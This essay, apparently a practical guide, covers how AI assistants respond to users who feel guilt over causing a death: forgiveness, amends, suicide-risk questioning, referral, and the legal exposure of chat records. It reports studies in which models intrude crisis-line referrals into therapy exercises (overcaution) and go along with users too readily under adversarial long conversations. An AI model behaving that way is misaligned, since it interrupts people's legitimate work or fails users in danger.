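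People also shouldn't expect a meeting to bring relief. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* reports that offenders who took part felt more compunction and more empathy for the victim. That is good for justice, but a driver who hopes to feel less guilty afterward could be disappointed.

### Whether an assistant can absolve anyone

Some users will ask, "Can you forgive me?" The objection to saying yes is that only the person wronged can forgive the wrong, and the driver wronged the friend who died. The friend's parents can forgive what the driver did to them, but not what the driver did to their son. The crash didn't harm the chatbot, so it isn't in a position to forgive the driver. Saying "He would have forgiven you" is worse, because the chatbot would be making up the dead friend's answer.

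The same objection doesn't apply to self-forgiveness. The driver wasn't the victim either, but forgiving themselves doesn't cancel anyone else's claim. The driver can stop hating themselves even if the parents stay angry for the rest of their lives. An assistant doesn't need the authority to pardon to help with this. It can help the driver tell an excuse from an explanation, or work out what they owe and to whom.

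A user may still feel absolved just because the assistant listened calmly. In the experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, people confessed to the victim, and nobody seems to have tested whether confessing to a chatbot leads people to take more responsibility or lets them avoid telling anyone else. So the assistant should be plain about what it can't give:

> I can't forgive you for this, because I wasn't the one you hurt. But I don't think you have to be forgiven before you're allowed to stop punishing yourself. If you have a faith, is there someone in it you'd trust with this?

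### Raising amends without setting a debt

The timing of a suggestion to make amends matters more than its wording. If a user writes hours after causing a crash, a first reply that suggests volunteering sounds like a punishment. The assistant can wait until the user asks what they can do or mentions a plan of their own.

Suppose the drinking driver asks, "How do I ever make up for this?" A well-meant reply could go wrong like this:

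> You can't bring him back, but you can make sure he didn't die for nothing. Have you thought about giving talks in schools?

Now the driver has to give the death a meaning, and no number of talks will do that. A better reply takes the impossible part away first:

> I don't think you can make up for his death, and I don't think anything you do should have to. You can make sure now that you never drive after drinking again. Later, you may want to do something for his family, or in his memory. You don't have to do any of this before you're allowed to sleep, eat, or see your friends. Is there something you've already been thinking about doing?

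The assistant can ask the sober driver the same last question, leaving out the part about drinking. Talk of repair may prolong the boat survivor's guilt, so the assistant should avoid it. The person who feels certain of having hit someone last night has nobody to make amends to. Donating "just in case", or posting an online apology to a stranger who may not exist, would be another compulsion.

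## Suicide risk and referral to professionals

Someone who believes nothing can make up for a death they caused may start to think they should die too, and guilt can make this seem fair. David Peters, for example, thought there would be some justice in dying on a motorcycle, as his victim had. When a user expresses such thoughts, an assistant has to find out how much danger they are in and help them contact a person who can help.

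### How closely guilt and suicidal thoughts are linked

*Trauma-related guilt as a mediator between post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal ideation* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,005 Japanese adults with probable PTSD. Participants reported their PTSD symptoms and guilt in November 2016, and their suicidal thoughts four months later. People who felt more guilt tended to have more suicidal thoughts, with a correlation of 0.235. Guilt accounted for about 6% of the variation in suicidal thinking (the square of the correlation), and PTSD severity accounted for about 13%.

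People with severe PTSD also tend to feel guilty, so part of the link with guilt may really be a link with PTSD. The published correlations give an estimate of what remains between people whose PTSD is equally severe:

(0.235 − 0.361 × 0.473) / √((1 − 0.361²)(1 − 0.473²)) = 0.08

PTSD has a correlation of 0.361 with suicidal thoughts and 0.473 with guilt. The correlation of 0.08 is small, but it is probably an underestimate because the PTSD questionnaire includes questions about blame and guilt. Chou and colleagues estimate that 12.7% of PTSD's effect on suicidal thoughts passes through guilt, with a margin of error from 3% to 22%.

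Calling this an "effect" overstates the evidence. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and income, but not for depression or for how suicidal people already were in November. People who were depressed and suicidal throughout could produce the same pattern even if guilt caused nothing.

Studies of soldiers and veterans suggest a stronger link between guilt and suicide risk. In a study of 100 Vietnam veterans with PTSD, described by Chou and colleagues, guilt about combat was the most significant predictor of both suicide attempts and preoccupation with suicide. Two later studies, of 366 and 69 military personnel, also linked guilt to suicidal thoughts. Having killed may also be a risk factor. In 2012, Shira Maguen and colleagues reported that Vietnam veterans with the most experience of killing had about twice the odds of suicidal thoughts, after adjusting for PTSD, depression, substance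 use and exposure to combat. If 10% of the other veterans had such thoughts, twice the odds would mean that about 18% of those with the most experience of killing did.

These military studies measured everything at one point in time, so they can't show whether guilt or suicidal thoughts came first. Guilt may lead to suicidal thoughts, but excessive guilt is also a symptom of depression, which can also cause them. No study appears to give a suicide rate for civilians who have accidentally killed someone. The evidence is a good reason for an assistant to ask users who express guilt whether they are having suicidal thoughts, but not to assume that they are.

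### Statements that should prompt a direct question

An assistant should ask about suicide when a user writes something like:

- "I deserve to die."
- "They should have lived, not me."
- "I wish I'd died in the crash too."
- "His parents would feel better if I were dead."
- "I can't live with this."
- "I just want to be with her."

Many people who say "they should have lived, not me" are expressing survivor's guilt and aren't thinking of killing themselves. The sentence alone doesn't show whether a user is suicidal, so the assistant has to ask. The remark about the parents is more worrying. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says that people seriously considering suicide come to believe that others would be better off without them. A driver who has killed someone's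 son can easily find reasons to believe this.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a list of warning signs that an American Association of Suicidology working group drew up. Threatening suicide, looking for ways to do it, and talking or writing about death call for immediate help. Hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood call for contact with a mental health professional. The users in this report have all come to talk about a death, so the assistant has to read "talking about death" more narrowly and notice when they start talking about their own death.

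The assistant should ask plainly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If it asks "Are you safe?", a driver who caused a crash might take this as a question about injuries and answer "yes, I only had bruises". Asking "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" suggests that the expected answer is no.

Research cited in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. People often worry that the question will put the idea into someone's head, and one of the better tests of this is a 2005 trial that Madelyn Gould led in New York high schools. It randomly assigned more than 2,300 students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions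 were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others, and the same was true among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with a chatbot asking the questions. It would be surprising if they were dangerous only when a chatbot asked them, but how the assistant responds to a "yes" could matter a great deal.

### What crisis counsellors do

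The 988 Lifeline, the US suicide and crisis line, teaches the public five steps: ask, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. In its guide for health workers who aren't mental health specialists, the World Health Organization says to ask about thoughts and plans of self-harm, remove anything the person could use to carry them out, and not leave someone at imminent risk alone. Samaritans, the British and Irish helpline, trains its volunteers to listen without judging or giving advice. The three organizations differ in how readily they tell people what to do, but most of their practice fits into six steps, and an AI assistant can do part of each.

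| Step | Crisis counsellor | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks directly about suicide | Can ask the same question |
| Listen | Lets the caller talk, and notices tone and silences | Can respond to what the user types, but a user who stops typing may be asleep or in danger |
| Judge how urgent it is | Asks about intention, plans, past attempts and reasons for living | Can ask, but can't check the answers |
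| Make a safety plan | Works out with the caller what to do when the thoughts get worse | Can help write one |
| Connect | Can bring in emergency services or another person | Can name a service and draft the first message |
| Follow up | May phone back within days | Usually can't start a conversation |

A safety plan is a short written list of the person's warning signs, things that help them cope, people and places that distract them, people they can ask for help, professional contacts, and ways to make their surroundings safer. In a 2018 study of 1,640 patients at US veterans' emergency departments, 3% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour over the next six months, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study wasn't randomised, and the effect of the plan can't be separated from that of the calls. An assistant can help with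 the plan but can't provide the calls, so it shouldn't promise the same benefit.

Judging urgency is the least reliable step, even for professionals. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. So when a user says they are not suicidal, the assistant should accept the answer, but ask again if the user later mentions something that could be preparation for suicide, such as having found someone to take their dog.

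### How well assistants respond

Early tests mostly looked at what chatbots would refuse to answer. In a 2025 RAND study, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and no chatbot directly answered the very high-risk ones. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Refusing to give dangerous information is essential, but chatbots also have to respond to users who write "I deserve to die" without asking for any information.

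*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores how well AI assistants help users in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and a weighted list of what a good reply should contain. Across 25 models, the median score was 71.4% and the best was 88.4%. Replies that clinicians edited using the list scored 98.7%.

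| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The high score for not moralising is encouraging for users who feel guilty, although these conversations weren't about people who had harmed someone. The models' main weakness was in guiding users to help after they recognised a crisis. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified.

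The 35.3% figure sounds worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. If the same share holds across the full 35.3%, about 2% of recognised crises, or one in 50, got no route to help. In a further group, the model had offered a route earlier but not in its final reply. That is a problem in a long chat, because a user who ignored a phone number early on may want it hours later.

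The ranking is less reliable than the pattern of weaknesses. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first but fell to seventh after adjusting for length. Its replies were the longest, with a median of 747 words, which a frightened person may not read. The drafting software also added a scoring criterion for safety disclaimers to every task. The median model met it only 8.3% of the time, so replies lost points for omitting disclaimers that few people in crisis would miss.

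*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement but only 79.9 on asking about suicide risk, where individual configurations ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Some assistants can therefore express concern and recommend help without finding out what the user intends. Setting models to reason for longer made no difference on average. A model judged all the conversations using standards set by clinicians, who gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

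Peart and colleagues ran a test that is more relevant to users who mention their guilt in passing. They worked with three mental health support workers to write everyday conversations in which a user also reveals signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The same five signs appeared either together in the twenty-first message or one at a time during the conversation. The support workers had decided how firm a good reply should be.

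| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, but four of the models responded far more weakly. For example, the drinking driver might ask for help with a letter to the insurer, mention that they haven't slept since the crash, ask about cancelling a lease, and remark that the friend was the better of the two, without any single message being an emergency.

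Despite the 3% figure, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Their standard was demanding, and in the most serious scenarios they expected the assistant to put the task aside. The test also ran without the safety systems that companies add to their products, and with the models' reasoning switched off.

Models newer than most of these are already in use. None of the three evaluations includes a user who has killed someone, so they can't show whether models respond differently when a user at risk of suicide has also done something seriously wrong.

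### Whether safety training does harm

An assistant can also respond too strongly. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy and had three other models judge the replies. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, but many interrupted the patient while they were reliving a traumatic memory by telling them to breathe, look around the room or remember that they were safe. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two.

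Gemini also treated memories as live emergencies in 49 cases. When a patient was recalling a hostage situation, it told them to follow the authorities' instructions. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with a driver who describes a crash from ten years ago in the present tense. "The child is lying in the road" could describe a flashback or a current emergency, and the assistant can find out by asking "Is this happening now?"

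Suhas and colleagues report that appropriateness scores fell sharply when the patient was at imminent risk, with three models scoring between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1. Only six of the 250 moments involved imminent risk, and Sonnet's score on those six is 0.72 in one of the paper's tables and 0.33 in another. The judges also disagreed widely about what was appropriate, with one giving an average score of 0.52 and another 0.90. No clinician checked their ratings.

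A second experiment used written exercises in which a therapist helps someone challenge an unhelpful thought. The researchers took 29 exercises about topics such as housework and added a line like "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself". Sonnet completed nearly all the exercises but often added a question about the person's safety, and its score for avoiding "safety interference" fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini continued the exercise without adding such a question, and the researchers called them robust.

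This scoring is backwards by the standards of crisis counselling. Someone who mentions thoughts of self-harm while talking about the washing-up needs to be asked about them, and Sonnet asked. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, failed by both standards. It left nearly 30% of these exercises unfinished and returned nothing in two cases.

The title's claim about training also goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers didn't compare any model before and after safety training. Their therapy examples do show that a crisis line can be the wrong response to distress that a therapist is already managing. Most users talking to an assistant at night have no therapist with them, so the finding supports asking before giving a number but doesn't justify leaving it out when the user is suicidal.

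### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described training ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first but many messages later write something its training should have prevented.

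The main addition since then is an optional feature for adults, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can nominate one adult, who has to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case before any notification goes out, and aim to do so within an hour. The notification gives only the general reason and no part of the chat, so a contact who doesn't know about the death wouldn't learn of it this way.

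The feature helps only people who have set it up. When NPR's reporters tried to do so in September 2026, ChatGPT's sign-up process didn't mention it, and the voice version at first suggested they were thinking of another app. Lockman doubts that a prompt from a chatbot will persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Someone who has also told nobody about the death may be even harder to persuade. Members of peer groups for suicidal people were more hopeful and told researchers they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

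Anthropic has partnered with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Peart and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they don't show how the model handles warning signs scattered through a conversation. California and New York now require developers of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but neither law covers the vaguer distress that Peart and colleagues tested.

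### Whom to refer, and to whom

Models already recommend professional help in most replies about mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to descriptions of 19 mental health situations. When a patient or relative appeared to be asking, another model classified 95% of the replies as advising them to see a professional. Human coders counted such advice less often, so the true figure may be lower, but it is still most of the replies.

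One description in the audit was of someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, with nothing to suggest a disorder. Models recommended supportive therapy in 54% of replies, though some of those replies were to a direct question about therapy. For PTSD, 92.4% recommended eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a recognised treatment in which the patient recalls a trauma while following a therapist's moving finger or a similar stimulus. None of the descriptions involved guilt or moral injury, so the audit doesn't show whether models would mention the treatments designed for guilt.

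If an assistant refers nearly everyone to a professional, users can't tell from the referral how urgent their situation is. The assistant's answer is more useful when it is based on what each user needs.

| Situation | Signs | Help to name |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | A plan, an intention to act soon, an attempt already begun, or doubt about getting through the night | Emergency number, crisis line, and someone who can be with them now |
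| Symptoms that last or disable | More than a month of nightmares, panic or constant self-blame; being unable to work, eat or look after children; heavy drinking; suicidal thoughts without a plan | A doctor and a trauma-focused therapist, with a crisis line as well for anyone having suicidal thoughts |
| Ordinary distress | Grief, guilt and poor sleep in the early weeks, while still managing daily life | A friend or relative, a peer group, a chaplain, or staff support at work |

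The one-month mark is a rough guide, based on the rule that doctors diagnose PTSD only after symptoms have lasted that long. A parent who can't get out of bed two weeks after a child's death shouldn't have to wait another two weeks for a referral.

The kind of specialist matters too. It would help the parent or either driver to ask for a therapist who treats trauma and has worked with guilt, because one who works only on fear may miss the main problem. The user who keeps asking whether they hit someone last night needs a therapist who treats OCD. Someone whose drinking has got worse since a crash also needs help with the drinking, and soon if they are still driving.

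Peer groups offer the company of people who have done the same thing, which most therapists can't. The Hyacinth Fellowship supports people who have unintentionally killed or seriously injured someone. A sober driver who has never met anyone else in that position might find it easier to talk there than to a friend. A driver who had been drinking should first check whether a group accepts people whose conduct was reckless, because being turned away could confirm what they already believe about themselves. No trial appears to have tested whether these groups reduce guilt or suicidal thoughts.

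Some hospitals run confidential peer support programmes for staff after a patient is harmed, such as RISE at Johns Hopkins and forYOU at the University of Missouri. An assistant could have asked Tania, the junior doctor, "Does your hospital have anyone for staff to talk to after a death?"

A chaplain is worth mentioning when the user's question is moral or religious. Chaplains are used to hearing confessions of serious wrong, and many talk to people of any faith or none. Hospitals, prisons, universities and armed forces employ them. But a chaplain isn't a substitute for a crisis line, and a user with a plan to die tonight needs the crisis line first.

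### When a hotline number ends the conversation

People who tell an assistant something shameful often complain that it gives them a crisis line number and stops there. Some evidence supports this complaint. Judd and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed successive risk factors for suicide to an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models available at the time and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited more conversation after a crisis disclosure.

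Users who have caused a death may be especially sensitive to a reply that only refers them elsewhere, because many already expect rejection. If someone writes for the first time that they killed a child and gets back a paragraph of phone numbers, they may conclude that even a machine is unwilling to listen.

There is still a serious case for stopping the conversation. An assistant can't send anyone to the user's home, and a warm conversation may take up the hour in which the user would otherwise have called someone. Long conversations can also go wrong. Rein and colleagues had people trained to provoke failures hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model. In 18 of them, the model broke the researchers' safety rules, most often by going along with the user too readily. Ordinary users would see fewer failures, since this was a deliberate attack on a single small model, but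 the result is a warning against assuming that more conversation is safer.

Sentio leaves the question open, and no trial has compared the two approaches with people in crisis. On present evidence, referring early and continuing to talk seems better. It gives the user the crisis number while they are still reading, and it avoids seeming to reject them. The assistant should use the rest of the conversation to get the user to a person, for example by asking who else is in the house, rather than spend two hours discussing whether the user deserves to live.

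Judd and colleagues used a five-part standard that combines the two. A good reply names the danger, shows concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives a specific service and invites them to keep talking. The assistant can ask about suicide first and give the service's number in the next message, unless the user has already made the danger clear.

Suppose the drinking driver writes, "He's dead because of me. I don't deserve to be alive." The assistant could reply:

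> I'm so sorry. I want to ask you about the last thing you said. Are you thinking about killing yourself?

If the driver says no, the assistant can thank them for answering and go back to what happened. If the driver says yes, but has no plan and doesn't expect to act tonight:

> I'm glad you told me. I'd like you to talk to a person about this tonight, because they can hear how you're doing and I can't. If you're in the US, you can call or text 988. You could start with "My friend died in a crash I caused, and I'm thinking about suicide." You don't need to explain the rest first. We can keep talking while you decide. Is there anyone who could come and be with you?

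The suggested opening line for the call may help most. Someone who dreads saying what they did has to tell a stranger within seconds, and reading a sentence aloud is easier than thinking of one. The reply doesn't argue with the driver about whether they deserve to live, because the driver could later decide, while alone, that they don't.

If the driver has a plan and means to carry it out, the reply should be shorter:

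> I'm worried that you could die tonight. Please call 911 now, or go to someone nearby and ask them to call. If there's something you were planning to use, move away from it. Write to me once you've called, or tell me what's stopping you.

If the driver doesn't call, the assistant needs to know why, because "I don't want the police here" and "My phone is about to die" need different answers. For example, it might suggest asking a neighbour for help, or a crisis line that the driver can text.

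The parent whose child died of a fever may need a referral that has nothing to do with an emergency. Six months later, the parent still wakes every night at the hour they decided to wait, has stopped working, and has told the assistant that they aren't suicidal:

> Six months of this, every night, is a lot to go through without help. Some treatments for what you're describing work on guilt as well as nightmares. Your doctor can refer you to a therapist who treats trauma. It would help to mention the guilt when you ask, because people often leave it out. I can help you write down what to say. Would you like to do that now, or tell me about him first?

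## Confidentiality, crimes and continuing danger

A user who describes a death to an assistant creates a written record. For the driver who had been drinking, that record may be a confession. The sober driver has committed no crime, but the child's family might sue, and their lawyers could use a message like "it's all my fault" even though it is untrue. People who feel guilty often blame themselves more than the facts justify, so a chat can make them look worse than a police report would.

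### Lawyers, therapists, priests and chatbots

The leading US case on confiding in a therapist is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot a man dead in 1991 and then had about fifty counselling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the notes. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could not force Redmond or the social worker to hand them over, because people won't speak frankly in therapy if they expect their words to be repeated in court.

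US law treats the four kinds of listener roughly as follows.

| Listener | An account of a past crime | A danger to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Privileged if the client is seeking legal advice | May usually speak up to prevent a death |
| Therapist | Privileged in federal courts, and in state courts with varying exceptions | May usually act, and in some states must |
| Priest | Every state gives some protection to confidential spiritual conversations | Depends on the state and the faith |
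| AI assistant | No privilege of its own | Depends largely on the company's policy |

English law is narrower. It gives privilege to conversations with lawyers, but a judge can order a therapist or a priest to disclose what someone told them.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, usually doesn't protect what users tell chatbots. It covers health plans and providers that bill for care, but not most consumer apps (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*).

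### Heppner and the rulings that differ from it

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out a defence after learning he was under investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these chats, and he argued that prosecutors should not see them.

The federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that they could. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their chats and might disclose them to others, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Sharing the chats with his lawyers afterwards made no difference. Rakoff accepted that the ruling might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

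Rakoff also quoted a law journal article's argument that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". The same reasoning would defeat a driver's claim that a chat about guilt was like a session with a therapist, though Rakoff wasn't ruling on therapy.

Four civil courts have been more protective. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York that shielded AI chats people had used to prepare their cases. In the New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, the other side demanded a man's entire ChatGPT account from OpenAI. The judge refused in June 2026 and wrote that people can reasonably expect some privacy when using AI tools. In the Texas case, the judge read the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private before ruling that such chats can qualify for protection, according to Foley's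 *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He still ordered the company to hand over pages that weren't genuine preparation for the case.

The law firm Gray Reed finds *Heppner* hard to reconcile with earlier decisions from the same federal district, which held that a criminal defendant's work product (material prepared for a case) is protected. Other courts don't have to follow Rakoff's ruling, so the law could still change.

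The protective rulings cover people preparing a case, so they are little help to a driver who confides to an AI assistant, "I'd had six drinks and I killed him." If prosecutors wanted that message, *Heppner* would be the closer precedent.

### How chats reach a court

The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued social media companies for harming his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one message, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about the settlement money. A lawyer for his side said the messages didn't affect the outcome, but the case shows that a lawsuit can expose chats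 the user thought were private.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly one account in ten million. The risk to a driver under investigation for a death is much higher than that. Police often find chats on a person's phone or computer, as the FBI did with Heppner, and then don't need to ask the company.

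### What therapists must and may report

A driver who is afraid to type out what happened may also be afraid to see a therapist. In *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* (2021), Murray and Ehlers wrote that the NHS code of practice lets therapists decide case by case whether to break confidentiality to help detect or punish a serious crime. In the United States, they wrote, therapists have a duty to report only current or imminent harm to others, and privacy laws forbid them to report past crimes.

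The NHS confidentiality code permits staff to disclose a patient's serious crime but doesn't require it. Northern Ireland is stricter than the rest of the UK because withholding information about a serious crime without a reasonable excuse is an offence there. In the US, the federal privacy rule lets health providers tell police about a patient who admits to a violent crime, but not if the patient admitted it in therapy. State laws make an exception for child abuse, which therapists must report if they suspect it, in some cases even after it has stopped.

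Duties about future danger also vary by state. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. The patient in that case had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. The Texas Supreme Court later declined to impose a duty to warn.

An assistant can therefore tell an American driver that a therapist generally can't report a past crash to the police, which may remove one reason for avoiding treatment. A British driver should ask the therapist about the limits of confidentiality before going into detail.

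### What developers review and report

OpenAI scans chats with automated systems, and trained staff review the ones these flag. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats against other people to the police, as the journalist Al-Sibai reported. By April 2026 the wording was firmer, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that "we notify law enforcement" when chats indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

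In the months between, an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025, but a second account stayed active. The province and victims' families are suing the company for negligence, and a US judge has ruled that it can't keep the shooter's chats secret. In another case, OpenAI did contact the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. TechSpot reports that he pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats.

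These reports concern violence that someone may be about to commit. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention past crimes, so an account of last month's crash should not normally lead to a police report, though a reviewer might still read it. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI has also said it doesn't automatically refer suicidal users to the police.

When governments ask for a user's data, OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar rule and usually tells the user about the request. But Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has let the company share consumer chats with police on its own "good faith belief". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the change only as clarifying when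 it may share data with third parties. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Rakoff found that the February 2025 policy already allowed some disclosures without a subpoena. An assistant should never tell a user that a chat will stay confidential.

The chatbot laws in California, New York and Illinois don't appear to make chats privileged or to require an assistant to report a past crime. The crisis-referral rules in California and New York concern danger to the user. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, so an assistant shouldn't call itself a therapist there. It shouldn't do so elsewhere either, because the user might then expect a therapist's confidentiality.

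### When to mention legal exposure

If someone writes "I killed my friend" and the reply begins "Please be aware that this conversation may be used as evidence," it sounds like an arrest. A person who already expects condemnation may close the window, and if they were suicidal, nobody will find out. The warning also can't protect them from what they have already typed, so delaying it by a message or two does little harm.

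Never mentioning the law is also a mistake, especially when the assistant is asking the questions. To judge fault honestly, it needs to know how much the driver drank or what the parent noticed that evening, and a prosecutor would want the same facts. An assistant that asks for them without mentioning who else might read the answers is helping to create evidence that could be used against the user.

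A reasonable test is whether legal proceedings are open or likely and the user is about to add facts that could matter in them. If both are true, the assistant should give a warning. The warning should come after the assistant has dealt with anyone's immediate safety and responded to what the user said, but before it asks for any such facts. If the assistant doesn't know whether a case is open, it can ask, "Are the police or a court still looking into this?"

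For the driver who had been drinking, the test works out like this:

| Stage | Whether to warn |
|---|---|
| The night of the crash | Yes, once everyone is safe and before any question about the drinking |
| Charged and awaiting trial | Yes, as soon as the driver starts to describe the drinking or the driving |
| Convicted, with an appeal or a family's lawsuit pending | Yes, if the facts are still in dispute |
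| All proceedings over | No, unless the driver brings up something new, such as another crash |

Before trial, the warning might read:

> I'm so sorry about your friend. Before you tell me more about that night, you should know that police or a court may be able to get hold of this chat, and it isn't protected like a talk with a lawyer. It would be safer to speak to a lawyer before you write down what you drank or how you were driving. You can still tell me how you're coping. Have you slept?

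If the same driver writes six years later, after serving a sentence, a warning about disclosing details would only interrupt them, because the court has already heard how much they drank.

The driver can still confess after the warning, which is a reply to the objection that it helps a guilty person get away with it. A lawyer can help them confess through a guilty plea, which carries more weight than a chat. The assistant should refuse to help invent a story, and it shouldn't suggest deleting the conversation, because destroying evidence during an investigation can be a crime.

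The sober driver needs the same warning while the police are still investigating, and so does the parent if there may be an inquest or a child-protection inquiry. The person who feels certain they hit someone last night shouldn't get the warning, because nothing suggests there was an accident.

### Harm that is still under way

Sometimes the person the user feels guilty about is still alive. A driver might write, "I hit a man on the back road and drove off. I think I killed him." The driver doesn't know that he is dead. A good reply is short:

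> Call 911 now and tell them where he is. He may still be alive. You don't have to explain how it happened before they'll send an ambulance. Write to me when you've called.

The emergency call should come before any discussion of the driver's guilt, because the man on the road may have only minutes to live and nobody else to help him. Any legal warning should also wait until after the call, even though the call may incriminate the driver, because the man's life matters more than the driver's position in court. Saving him would also spare the driver a second, better-founded reason for guilt.

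The assistant usually can't phone for help itself, and a company's review of flagged chats is too slow and is mainly meant to catch planned violence. The assistant shouldn't let the driver think that help is already on its way. The situation is urgent only if there is some sign of a collision, and the user who keeps asking about last night hasn't described one.

A child may also be in danger now. If the bereaved parent mentions that their younger daughter has a fever tonight and is hard to wake, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance before it says anything more about her brother. Another user may confess to shaking a baby last week. The baby needs a doctor today even if she seems well, since a brain injury may not show, and another adult should look after her in the meantime. The hospital may have to report what happened, which the assistant needn't lead with but should say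 if the user asks.

The driver who had been drinking may still be drinking. If they have finished a bottle of wine and want to drive to the place where their friend died, the danger is to strangers on the road as well as to the driver. In many US states, a therapist's duty to protect applies only when a patient threatens someone identifiable, so it might not cover this. An assistant doesn't need a legal duty to ask someone not to drive:

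> I'm asking you to please not drive tonight. Could you give your keys to someone, or put them where you can't easily get at them? I'd like to hear about your friend, and you can tell me from where you are.

If the driver is staying in tonight but drives home from the bar most weekends, the assistant has time to listen first. It should still raise the driving in the same conversation, because the driver may not come back before the next weekend.
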